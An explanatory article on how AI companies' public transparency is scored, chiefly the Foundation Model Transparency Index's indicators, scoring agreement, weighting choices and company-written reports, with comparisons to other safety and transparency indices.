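# How AI developers' public transparency is measured and verified

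## What is measured when a company's transparency is scored

An AI company's transparency is the degree to which the public can access information about the company and its models, such as what data a model was trained on, how much computing power the training took, which dangers the company tested for, who uses the model, and under what rules. Companies decide most of what they disclose, although the European Union and California now have laws that require some disclosure. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to score transparency so that regulators, customers and journalists can compare companies and track changes from year to year.

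The main project that scores AI companies' transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which is led from Stanford University and run yearly. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that developers adapt to many products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, and they averaged 37 points. Two editions later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a revised set of questions, and they averaged just under 41.

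Each of the 100 indicators is a specific question, with a definite answer, about what a company discloses, such as whether it states the size of its training data. An index combines many indicators into one score, as the United Nations' Human Development Index combines figures on health, schooling and income to rank countries. The FMTI's upstream indicators cover what went into the model, its model indicators cover the model and its release, and its downstream indicators cover the model's use and effects.

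A disclosure is a statement that the company itself has published or submitted for publication. A newspaper's estimate of a model's training cost does not count toward the company's score, even if it is public and correct. Submitted statements are included because, since 2024, the FMTI has invited companies to write reports for it to publish, and some information becomes public only in those reports. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a project in which language models score company documents, counts only what a searcher can find online, on the ground that regulators and customers have nothing else to work with.

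Computer scientists also use "transparency" for attempts to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Bommasani and colleagues exclude that sense, and none of the scores discussed here measure it.

### Transparency and openness

Openness, meaning public access to a model's weights, is different from transparency, though people often treat them as the same. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it. In the 2025 FMTI, Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, kept the weights of its Palmyra X5 model closed and scored 72 out of 100, the second-highest result. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, let anyone download its Qwen 3 model and scored 26, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of Stanford CRFM, the centre behind the project.

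An engineer can determine a model's size and design from its weights, but not where the training data came from, how much electricity the training used or how many people use the product. Writer and Alibaba each earned three of four points for basic information about the model itself, but their scores differed on information that the weights don't reveal. Writer earned all nine points for computing power and all five for usage data, while Alibaba earned one point for computing power and none for usage data.

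Part of the 46-point gap may come from how the reports were prepared. Writer prepared its own report for the index, while the FMTI team compiled Alibaba's from public documents, and reports prepared by companies scored about twice as high on average. However, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) records that Meta scored only 31, even though it prepared its own report and released the weights of its Llama 4 model.

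Wan and colleagues report that openness and transparency nevertheless go together on average. The five developers with open weights average 50 points, and the eight with closed weights average 35. But the higher open average is due entirely to IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66). The median open developer scored 32 and the median closed developer 37, so a company's release of weights is weak evidence of what else it publishes.

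Openness is also a property of a model, not of a company. Alibaba released a model with closed weights in February 2026 (Epoch AI, *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*). Even open releases fall well short of giving full access to how a model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

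### The documents

Anyone who scores a company from public sources reads mostly the same kinds of documents. A model card is a short, structured description of a single model, in a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), such documentation is meant to disclose a system's training data, intended use, performance limits and known failures. A system card covers the whole product, including the filters and tools that the company puts around the model. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for the long reports on risk tests that they publish with new models. A technical report reads like a research paper and covers architecture, training method and test results.

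A usage policy states who may use a model and for what. All 13 companies in the 2025 index had published which uses they allow and forbid. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do in that case. Seven of the 13 disclosed risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would, for instance, add safety screening or hold a model back. Searchers also check terms of use, privacy policies, change logs, code repositories and filings with regulators.

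A technical report or model card may omit basic information about the model. OpenAI stated in its GPT-4 technical report that it had left out the model's size, hardware, training computation and data. Six companies in the 2025 index (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) earned no points for basic model information, and Wan and colleagues note that the cards and reports many of them publish generally lack it. Some documents are late or never published. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its model card for Gemini 2.5 so long after the model that British lawmakers took up the matter.

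*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compared the cards of open-weight models and found that popularity explained less than one percent of the variation in documentation depth. A card's safety content depended mostly on which developer wrote it. This finding gives some support for scoring companies as well as individual models.

### The five steps of an index

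Wan and colleagues break the making of an index into five steps, and a single indicator is enough to follow them through.

1. **Design the indicators.** One of the 100 is whether the company discloses the size of the data behind its model.
2. **Select the companies.** In 2025 the team contacted 23 and scored 13, each on its flagship model.
3. **Gather information.** Seven companies, Writer among them, submitted reports that went through the indicators one by one. For the other six, including Alibaba, the team searched public documents. It also ran a search agent, a language model that issues its own web searches, reads documents and reports evidence for each indicator.
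4. **Score it.** Two team members independently gave each company a 1 or a 0 on data size, as on every other indicator, and discussed the cases where they differed.
5. **Let the companies respond.** Each company received its provisional scores with the reasons for them, and could object or supply more.

Five of the 13 companies, including Writer and Alibaba, received the point for data size in the final scores. During the last step of the 2025 scoring, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. A published score therefore reflects how much effort a company put into this exchange as well as what it had published beforehand.

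### Errors and agreement

Gathering material and scoring it produce different kinds of errors, and researchers measure each kind differently. Suppose a company has published material that satisfies 50 of 100 indicators. A searcher reports material for 40 indicators, and 36 of those reports are correct. Two scorers then independently mark all 100 indicators.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
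| False negative | Information that is public but that the searcher failed to find | 50 − 36 = 14 false negatives |
| False positive | Material reported as satisfying an indicator that does not satisfy it | 40 − 36 = 4 false positives |
| Recall | Share of the public information that the searcher found | 36 of 50, or 72% |
| Precision | Share of the searcher's reports that are right | 36 of 40, or 90% |
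| Agreement rate | Share of items on which two scorers independently give the same score | Same score on 85 of 100, or 85% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | Agreement beyond what two scorers would reach by luck | 85% observed, 55% expected by luck: (85 − 55) / (100 − 55) = 0.67 |

Precision is easier to measure than recall because an expert can check the 40 reports and remove the bad ones. Recall depends on the total number of relevant reports, 50 in this example, which nobody knows for a real company. Researchers estimate the total by comparing what two searchers found, but reports that both missed aren't counted, so the resulting recall tends to be too high.

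The usual chance-corrected measure for two scorers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement depends on how often each scorer awards a point. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters because scorers often agree by chance when they give most indicators the same score. If two scorers each awarded points at random to 95 percent of the indicators, which is IBM's score, they would still agree on about 90 of 100 (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). For a company that satisfies half the indicators, scorers awarding points at random at that rate would agree on only about 50.

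In the 2023 FMTI, the agreement rate was 85.2 percent and kappa was 0.67, which researchers conventionally describe as substantial agreement. The rate rose to 89.4 percent in 2025. Provisional scores that year averaged about 31 points, so chance alone would have produced roughly 57 percent agreement. That puts kappa near 0.75, which suggests the improvement is real.

Some studies use Krippendorff's alpha instead, which also works with more than two scorers, missing scores and graded scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. If scorers disagree on 10 percent of items but would be expected to disagree on 40 percent by chance, alpha is 0.75. Neither measure detects an error that the scorers share, such as when two people read the same incomplete file and both wrongly conclude that a company has disclosed nothing.

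### Published, useful, true

Readers of a transparency score can easily confuse three questions: whether the company published something, whether what it published is detailed enough to be useful, and whether it is true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these questions for training data. A company that says its data include copyrighted books has published something, but a novelist who wants to know whether a particular book is included would need some way to look up its title in the data. Even a detailed catalogue could be wrong, and questioning the model would not be enough to check it, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it.

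An index like the FMTI measures whether a company published something, and covers usefulness only as far as each indicator's wording requires. The early editions gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, however incomplete, but Wan and colleagues came to think that a phrase as broad as "text generation" helped nobody. The 2025 indicator requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically trained for in the last stage of development. This is stricter, but a company that barely meets the requirement still gets the same point as one that publishes ten times as much. Shen and colleagues also object that the FMTI's original data indicators are not tied to a purpose such as copyright or privacy protection. The objection is fair, since detail that satisfies a researcher may not help a novelist concerned about copyright.

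Scorers compare what a company wrote with the wording of the indicator, not with the company's records, so the score doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. IBM, for instance, earned a point for stating that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build. Wan and colleagues observe that outsiders find such costs very hard to estimate, which leaves little to check the figure against.

A company earns a point for disclosing what it does, even if it behaves badly. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, a company that pays the workers who label its training data one cent an hour and says so earns the point on wages, while a company that pays them $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it does not.

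Shen and colleagues apply precision and recall to the truth of a company's disclosures. A company's list of its training data has high precision if the company trained on the items in it, and high recall if it leaves nothing out. Statistical tests on a model can give evidence that it trained on a listed text. Omissions are much harder to catch, because the tester has to guess what is missing before testing for it. Omissions from reports on safety tests are also hard to catch. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information seldom reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

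## How indicators are chosen and combined into a score

An FMTI indicator has four parts: a name, a short definition, notes on what earns the point, and an invented example of a disclosure that would earn it. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the scored report on the company's Claude 4 model, lists these beside what Anthropic had disclosed, the score and the reason for it. In slightly simplified wording, the indicator on data size looks like this:

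| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Data size |
| Definition | Does the company disclose the size of the data it used to build the model? |
| Notes | The company must give separate figures for text, images and other kinds of data, in suitable units and to at least one significant figure. The figures must cover the data it trained on, not data it collected and left unused. |
| Example | 3 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, 1 million images and 500,000 hours of audio |

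Anthropic scored 0 here because it treats the figure as proprietary. Other decisions are less simple and depend on the notes. To earn the point for basic model properties, a company has to disclose the model's input types, output types, size, components and architecture. Anthropic had published only the input and output types, so it scored 0. Notes on other indicators are far more lenient. Any quantitative assessment of a model's benefits earns the point for benefits, and Anthropic earned it with a single case study about pupils in five African countries.

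The same disclosure can earn a point on one indicator but not on another. Anthropic named outside organisations that had tested Claude 4 for dangers, including Apollo Research and the British and American governments' AI institutes. This earned it the point for the indicator on which parties a company contracts to assess risks. The indicator on evaluation before release also requires the terms of the arrangement, such as who controls publication of the results and whether any payment was made. Anthropic scored 0 on that indicator because it had not disclosed those terms.

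### The 2025 indicators

The FMTI team wrote the current indicators between January and March 2025, drawing on research literature, changes in the industry and its experience with two earlier editions. The index's advisory board and outside AI researchers then reviewed them. They fall into three domains and 19 subdomains:

| Domain | Indicators | Subdomains, with the number of indicators in each |
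|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Data acquisition (12), compute (9), data properties (5), data processing (3), methods (3), other resources (2) |
| Model | 30 | Release (8), risks (5), model mitigations (5), model information (4), model access (4), capabilities (4) |
| Downstream | 36 | Impact (7), post-deployment monitoring (7), usage data (5), acceptable use policy (5), downstream mitigations (5), model behaviour policy (4), accountability (3) |

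Data acquisition covers how a company can get training data: public datasets, web crawling, its own users, licences, paid workers and other AI models. Compute covers hardware and training time as well as energy, carbon and water. Mitigations reduce a model's risks, either through further training or through safeguards for the people and businesses that use it. The impact indicators cover who uses the model and in which products, and the accountability indicators cover oversight bodies, whistleblower protection and promises to governments.

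The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. For 2025 the team kept nine unchanged, made 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones, and wrote 55 new ones. Some of the new indicators cover developments since 2023, such as training on data from other AI models and the protocols that let AI agents exchange information with other software. Others concern the company more than the model, such as how it organises its staff and what it plans to release next.

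The team also made several indicators stricter. Seven of the 13 companies met the new requirement to list the capabilities they had specifically trained for. Anthropic had described Claude 4's strengths in several places but scored 0 because it had not said which ones it had deliberately trained for.

The requirement for reproducibility is also stricter. A company now earns the point only if it releases the code and the prompts (the exact instructions given to the model) under an open-source licence, so that outsiders can repeat its tests. Wan and colleagues report that only AI21 Labs and IBM did this for capability tests, only IBM did it for risk tests, and no company did it for tests of mitigations. Anthropic argued that it uses public tests, but it had not published the details of how it ran them. On one test, for instance, it had added its own instructions to the standard ones, and such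 small changes can alter a result.

Anthropic's objection to the indicator on risk tests is stronger. The company keeps some of these tests private because they contain dangerous information, and because a model might later train on published questions, which would make the test worthless. Both are good reasons for secrecy, at least for tests on subjects like biological weapons. But the indicator requires code and prompts for all of a company's risk tests, so a company that withholds only the dangerous ones scores 0, the same as one that withholds everything.

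The team made the questions about data sources easier. Earlier editions asked about all of a company's sources, and companies disclosed nothing. The 2025 indicators ask only for the top five sources of each kind by volume, and the team was lenient about how companies ranked them. Even so, few companies answered, and only IBM names the sources of its licensed data. The limit also leaves out smaller sources, which may matter a great deal to the people whose work or personal details are in them.

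### Credit for information that another party holds

Many developers rent hardware from cloud companies and may not know how much electricity or water a training run consumed. Under a rule introduced in 2025, such a developer still gets the point if it states what information it lacks and why, and names the party it depends on. The indicators on energy, carbon and water all include this rule, and several others have similar ones. For example, a developer can earn the point on data workers' pay, location and protections by disclosing that it doesn't know them, and the point on payments for licensed data by disclosing that its contracts forbid it to share the terms.

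The rule is defensible because a company cannot publish information it does not have, and if it names its cloud provider, readers at least know whom to ask. Without the rule, companies that own their data centres would have an advantage unrelated to their willingness to disclose.

The FMTI gives a developer that explains why it has no energy figure the same point as one that publishes the figure. This differs from giving credit for admitting that something does not exist. A company that says it has no bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) has answered the question completely, whereas readers referred to a cloud provider still don't know how much energy the training used.

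A developer that knows its own training computation can also estimate some of the missing figures. The example disclosures that Stanford CRFM supplies with the indicators estimate energy use by dividing the training computation, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, by the number of operations that the chips perform per megawatt-hour, 3.74 × 10²¹, which gives about 13,000 megawatt-hours. They then use averages for American data centres to estimate carbon emissions and water use. AI21 Labs, which rented cloud hardware for its 2025 model, had published estimates of energy and carbon a year earlier.

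The exceptions for data workers and contracts are harder to defend. A developer pays the firms that hire data workers and could require them to report wages, so giving it a point for not knowing the wages removes a reason to ask. Contracts are also partly the developer's choice. Anthropic scored 0 on payments for licensed data because it called the information proprietary without claiming that a contract forbade disclosure. If it had signed confidentiality clauses and said so, it would have earned the point, even though the public would have learned nothing more about the payments.

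Giving companies credit for disclosing that they lack information probably raised some published scores. Writer's five points for usage data include one for the amount of usage. Yet Wan and colleagues find that no company gives detailed statistics on this, and they note that Writer and IBM report lacking information from the businesses that deploy their models. The rule is a fair way to measure candour, but the resulting scores overstate how much the public can find out. The FMTI could fix this by marking such points separately in the published scores.

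The team adopted both this rule and the top-five limit partly because of conversations with companies. Such conversations help the team avoid questions that companies can't answer, but they also give the companies some influence over the criteria used to score them.

### The 2025 scores

Companies earned an average of 9.2 of the 34 upstream points (27 percent), 13.8 of the 30 model points (46 percent) and 17.8 of the 36 downstream points (49 percent). The table gives each company's total and its average across the 15 subdomains with at least four indicators.

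| Company | FMTI score (every indicator counts equally) | Average of 15 subdomains (every subdomain counts equally) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 93% |
| Writer | 72 | 69% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 64% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 52% |
| Google | 41 | 40% |
| Amazon | 39 | 42% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 33% |
| Meta | 31 | 37% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 29% |
| Mistral | 18 | 20% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 16% |
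| xAI | 14 | 17% |

The 2025 paper gives two totals each for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28). The higher figures are correct. Meta's percentages in the 15 subdomains convert to 31 points. Wan and colleagues also report an average of 36 for the seven companies from Anthropic down to Alibaba. That average is 35.7 with totals of 46 and 31, but it would round to 35 if either company had the lower total. Given these totals, Mistral's score must be 18 to produce the overall average of 40.69.

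Scores vary most in the upstream domain, where IBM earned all 34 points and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from describing their training data, and partly to competition over computing power. IBM's score shows that these pressures don't force a company to withhold information. Among the subdomains in the table's second column, data properties such as size and mix of languages have the lowest average score, at 15 percent.

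In the model domain, scores run from 5 to 28. All 13 companies earned the points for publishing terms of use and a change log, and none earned the point for measuring how much its training data overlaps with the questions in its capability tests. Indicators that every company passes or every company fails affect the average score but not the ranking. They can still be worth keeping. The overlap indicator, for example, shows that the public lacks this information about every model in the index.

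Downstream scores range from 7 to 33. They are high for documents that companies need anyway when they sell a product, averaging 69 percent for acceptable use policies and 75 percent for downstream mitigations. The average is 25 percent for usage data and 29 percent for impact.

### What equal weighting does

When each indicator is worth one point, topics with more indicators count for more. Data acquisition has 12 indicators and capabilities has four, so data acquisition counts three times as much. Combining the same answers differently can change how the companies rank.

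Google beats Amazon 41 to 39 in the FMTI, but Amazon leads 42 percent to 40 if the 15 subdomains in the table count equally. Part of the reason is that the table omits the four smallest subdomains (data processing, methods, other resources and accountability), where Google earned six points and Amazon four. On the remaining 15, the companies are level at 35 points each. Equal weights then favour Amazon because a point is worth more in a small subdomain. Amazon's one-point lead in capabilities is worth 25 percentage points, while Google's two-point lead in data acquisition is worth only 17.

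If all 19 subdomains count equally, Google is ahead again, by about 41.8 percent to 40.4. There is therefore little reason to call either company more transparent based on these totals. The gap is also small compared with the uncertainty in scoring, since the two scorers initially disagreed on 138 of 1,300 decisions, an average of between ten and eleven per company.

DeepSeek and Meta also swap places in the table, because all of Meta's points are in the 15 larger subdomains and five of DeepSeek's are not. The large differences are more stable, and IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Anthropic are the top four in both columns, in the same order.

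A team could instead give more weight to the indicators it considers more important, as the AI Transparency Atlas does with its sections. Unequal weights make the team's judgment about importance explicit, but the team still has to justify them. With equal weights, a topic's share of the score depends on how many indicators the team wrote for it, so the judgment is easier to overlook.

### Graded scales

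A yes-or-no indicator treats a company that discloses almost everything the same as one that discloses nothing. Other projects use graded scales to avoid this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist and is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A score of 10 percent means that the framework barely addresses the criterion, 25 percent that it covers it partly with sparse detail, and 50 percent that it covers it moderately with important gaps.

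One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". The team weighted the criteria by its own judgment of their importance, but gave equal weight to four broad dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

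Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 54 percent, so much of the shortfall is in things that at least one competitor already does. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and a low score doesn't mean that a company is less open than its rivals. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third, which is a possible conflict of interest. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores.

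The detail makes the scores less reliable. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" is not always clear. Moving one criterion of average weight from 25 to 50 percent changes a total by about 0.4 points, so two or three disputed judgments could reverse the order of Meta, at 21 percent, and Google DeepMind, at 20. One researcher scored each dimension, and two others then reviewed the results. This can catch mistakes, but it doesn't produce an agreement rate like the FMTI's 89.4 percent, which comes from pairs of people scoring independently.

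The scale's steps are also uneven, so when the team averages the scores, a move from 25 to 50 percent counts two and a half times as much as a move from 0 to 10 percent, although a company's first mention of a risk may matter more.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies even more on judgment. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Their grades convert to US grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The evidence included the companies' own publications, news articles and a survey of the companies. Information sharing, with ten indicators, is only one of the six domains, so the overall grade mostly reflects how the experts judge a company's conduct. For example, they marked Anthropic down for military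 work, which does not affect an FMTI score.

| | Wan and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | What companies disclose | What safety frameworks commit companies to | How responsibly companies behave |
| Scale | 100 yes-or-no indicators | 65 criteria, seven steps each | 37 indicators, letter grades |
| Evidence | Company reports and public documents | Safety frameworks only | Public material, news and a survey |
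| Highest and lowest | IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 (of 100) | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% | Anthropic 2.66, Mistral 0.33 (of 4.3) |

Eight companies appear in both the FMTI and the AI Safety Index. Among them, Anthropic ranks first in both, but DeepSeek ranks fourth in the FMTI and seventh in the AI Safety Index. The two editions are seven months apart, so some of the difference may reflect real change. However, DeepSeek earned 12 of its 32 FMTI points for information about its model, its computing power and its release, and only two for risks and model mitigations. The AI Safety Index's experts gave it an F in four of their six domains.

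Letter grades add their own thresholds. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) both received a C despite a difference of 0.27 points, while a smaller difference of 0.22 points separated Alibaba's D- (0.87) from xAI's F (0.65).

The main advantage of yes-or-no indicators is that outsiders can check them. Anyone can compare a published disclosure with the notes and see whether the 1 or 0 is right, and a company can see exactly what it would have to publish to earn the point. But these indicators give no partial credit and don't reward a company for doing more than the minimum.

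Anthropic suggested recovering some of the partial credit by splitting the indicator on basic model properties into its five parts. Each part would still have a yes-or-no answer, and Anthropic would have earned two of the five. If each part counted as a full point, basic properties would weigh five times as much as before, so the team would have to count each part as a fifth of a point or accept the extra weight. For a disclosure with clearly separable parts, splitting the indicator seems better than using a graded scale. It would not help with questions of quality that require judgment, such as whether a company has explained a risk well.

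### Who the information is for

A more basic objection is that an index should start from the people who will use the information, not from a list of topics. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should publish what helps particular readers make decisions. Investors need to know how AI affects a company's finances, governments how it affects society, and civil society groups how it affects people's rights, while safety researchers need technical detail. Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow the test of materiality from financial reporting, which treats information as material if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. Under this test, technical benchmark results may be material to researchers but not to investors.

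Both writers have long experience of corporate reporting on issues such as climate change and human rights. They also disclose a stake in the subject. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own recommendations for what companies should report, and the organization is a client of Allison-Hope's.

They do not discuss the FMTI, but their argument applies to it. The index gives one point for publishing the organisation chart and one for publishing the results of risk tests, though hardly any reader needs both equally. In its responses to the indicators, Anthropic similarly complained that it could not see how the number of customers with early access to a model showed whether the company was acting responsibly.

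An index can answer part of this objection by publishing the score on every indicator, as the FMTI does, so that readers can add up the ones they care about. The result may be very different from the total. For example, a reader concerned about dangerous uses could add up the ten indicators on risks and model mitigations, where OpenAI earned seven points and Writer four, although Writer's total is more than twice OpenAI's. A reader concerned about the resources AI consumes could instead use the nine compute indicators, where Writer earned all nine points and OpenAI none.

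Allison-Hope and Wallace themselves want disclosures that readers can compare between companies and from year to year, which requires standard topics and methods. An index provides both, but separate reports for separate audiences might not. A fixed list of indicators can also help people whose questions come up later, such as a court that needs to know what data a company trained its models on years earlier.

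The reply is weaker where the list is incomplete, because reweighting can't add a question that the team never asked. Allison-Hope and Wallace want investors to learn things that the FMTI hardly covers, such as which risks matter most to the business and who on the board is responsible for them. Many readers will also see only the total, and a company that wants a better ranking has reason to pursue whichever points are easiest to earn, whether or not anyone needs the information.

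The scores suggest that companies disclose more when their customers demand it. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68 points, and the seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more transparency because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. But four companies are a small group, and Amazon scored only 39.

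## Reports that companies write about themselves

For the first FMTI, in 2023, the research team searched the web for what each company had published. Since 2024, the team has asked each company to report on itself against all 100 indicators, and then scores and publishes the reports.

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give four reasons for replacing researchers' searches with company reports. Searchers can miss documents scattered across many websites. The information they find often relates only loosely to an indicator, which leaves more to the scorer's judgment. Searching also gives companies no opportunity to disclose anything new, and it takes researchers a lot of time.

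The 2024 reports also record whether the disclosure for each indicator is new. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the scored report on the company's Granite model, lists the data size disclosure as not new.

Companies earn points only for explicit statements. A company that trained a model on its own hardware but considers this too obvious to mention scores 0 on the question of who owns the hardware. The team also accepts blank answers, on the assumption that companies know their own documents best. That assumption is doubtful because in several cases in 2023, the team found published material that satisfied an indicator although the company had not thought so. Company-written reports can therefore contain false negatives too.

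Companies also choose which of their models the index scores. The index team asks each company for its flagship model, judged by the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its effect on society. But the team can't see enough of a company's operations to check the choice, so a company could raise its score by submitting its best-documented model instead.

### What the 2024 reports added

Fourteen of the 19 developers that the team contacted for the 2024 edition submitted reports. On average, each made new information public for 16.6 indicators. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that this raised the average score by 14.2 points, to 58.

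AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha earned roughly half of their points by disclosing new information. Writer, for example, reported that it trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Even detailed answers can be unclear. Writer gave the total as 910,000 chip-hours, but 1,024 chips running for 74 days would make about 1.8 million.

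Much of the new information concerned the people who create or label training data. Three developers said they used no such workers from outside their own organisations, which counts as a full answer. The average score for data labour was 50 percent with these three developers and 36 percent without them. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

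Companies also told the team why they left answers out. Some had the information but feared losing trade secrets or being sued over training data. Others did not have it and would have had to produce it at considerable cost or get it from a cloud provider or customer. Large companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing an answer.

### Participation in 2025

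Seven of the 23 companies contacted for the 2025 edition submitted reports, and all seven had also written reports in 2024. Stanford CRFM puts the participation rate at 30 percent, down from 74 percent a year earlier. Companies had four weeks to collect answers from their departments and decide what to release, and they could ask for up to two more weeks.

The team wrote reports on six of the other companies because of their importance, and left ten unscored. Wan and colleagues name nine of the ten: Zhipu AI and Stability AI, which did not reply, and 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined. One company said it does not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

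A third argued that this kind of transparency does not suit companies that sell to other businesses. These companies may well give information directly to their customers, who can demand it in a contract. But the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, so such companies can disclose information publicly too.

A company that refuses to write a report may still receive a score. Mistral did not write one and received a public score of 18, while Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined and received no score. A company that expects a low score may therefore do better to refuse, unless the team considers it too important to leave out.

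### Why company-written reports score higher

Stanford CRFM (2025) lists who wrote each of the 13 reports, which makes it possible to calculate the averages from the published scores.

| Author of the report | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 379 / 7 = 54.1 | 41 |
| The FMTI team | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 150 / 6 = 25.0 | 22 |

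Part of the 29-point gap reflects differences in who the companies sell to. All four companies that sell mainly to businesses wrote their own reports. Among the nine that serve consumers, the three that wrote their own reports (Google, OpenAI and Meta) average 35.7 points and the other six average 25.0, a gap of only about 11 points.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. They think the main one is that companies use the reports to reveal information that no outsider could find. The other is that companies which are more open in general are more willing to write a report.

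As evidence that reports reveal hidden information, they note that only company-written reports earned a point on 20 of the 34 upstream indicators (59 percent), compared with 17 percent of model indicators and 22 percent of downstream ones. Some of the upstream indicators cover things that companies rarely publish otherwise, such as an organisation chart.

The 59 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. None of the six team-written reports earned a point on those 20 indicators, but the companies might have answered if they had written the reports themselves. An indicator is also counted even if only one company earned the point, and IBM earned every upstream point.

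The other company-written reports suggest that willingness to disclose matters a great deal. On the 26 indicators in three upstream subdomains (data acquisition, data properties and compute), IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 19 points. Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta average only 4, barely more than the 2.5 points of the six companies that wrote no report. Those four companies could have described their data and computing power as IBM did, but mostly chose not to.

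Amazon acknowledged that it does not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with details such as the model's size, could help competitors reconstruct its methods and help attackers find weaknesses. A company can have this reason for secrecy whether or not it takes part in the index.

Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publicly releasing something: its training code, the model's weights, a change log, terms of use, the model's intermediate reasoning, and documentation on responsible use. Writing a report should have little effect on these scores, yet the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others 3.5. This supports the view that the more transparent companies are the ones that volunteer to write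 reports.

Six indicators are too few to show how much of the gap this explains. The difference in the share of available points earned is 18 percentage points on these six indicators and 29 on the whole index. But every company earned the points for terms of use and a change log, and the difference on the other four indicators is 27 percentage points.

The 2024 reports give a better idea of how much companies reveal when asked, because the team recorded which disclosures were new. If reports again added about 14 points, they would explain roughly half of the 2025 gap. This is a rough estimate, since the 2025 indicators are different and the companies still taking part were mostly the keenest. Both explanations are probably right, and a score based on a team-written report is not directly comparable with one based on a company's own report. This makes Anthropic's score of 46 more notable,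 because it was higher than those of four companies that wrote their own reports, although Anthropic did comment on its provisional scores.

### Measuring disclosure or causing it

Asking companies for new information changes what an index measures. During the 2024 scoring, AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, the model it was scored on. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues say that some of these disclosures were new and resulted from the index. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House such protections had published nothing about them by the end of 2024.

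IBM is the clearest case of a company tailoring its report to the index. In 2025 the team gave companies an example answer for each indicator for the first time, and almost every IBM answer follows the example's format. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, though the indicators also changed.

When a company copies the format, readers can compare its answers more easily, and it is less likely to leave out a required detail. IBM also had to supply its own facts, such as what its model cost. But IBM's score partly reflects how carefully it followed the instructions, and a well-formatted answer can still have gaps. For example, the risk-test results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are for Granite 3.0, while the assessment covered Granite 3.3.

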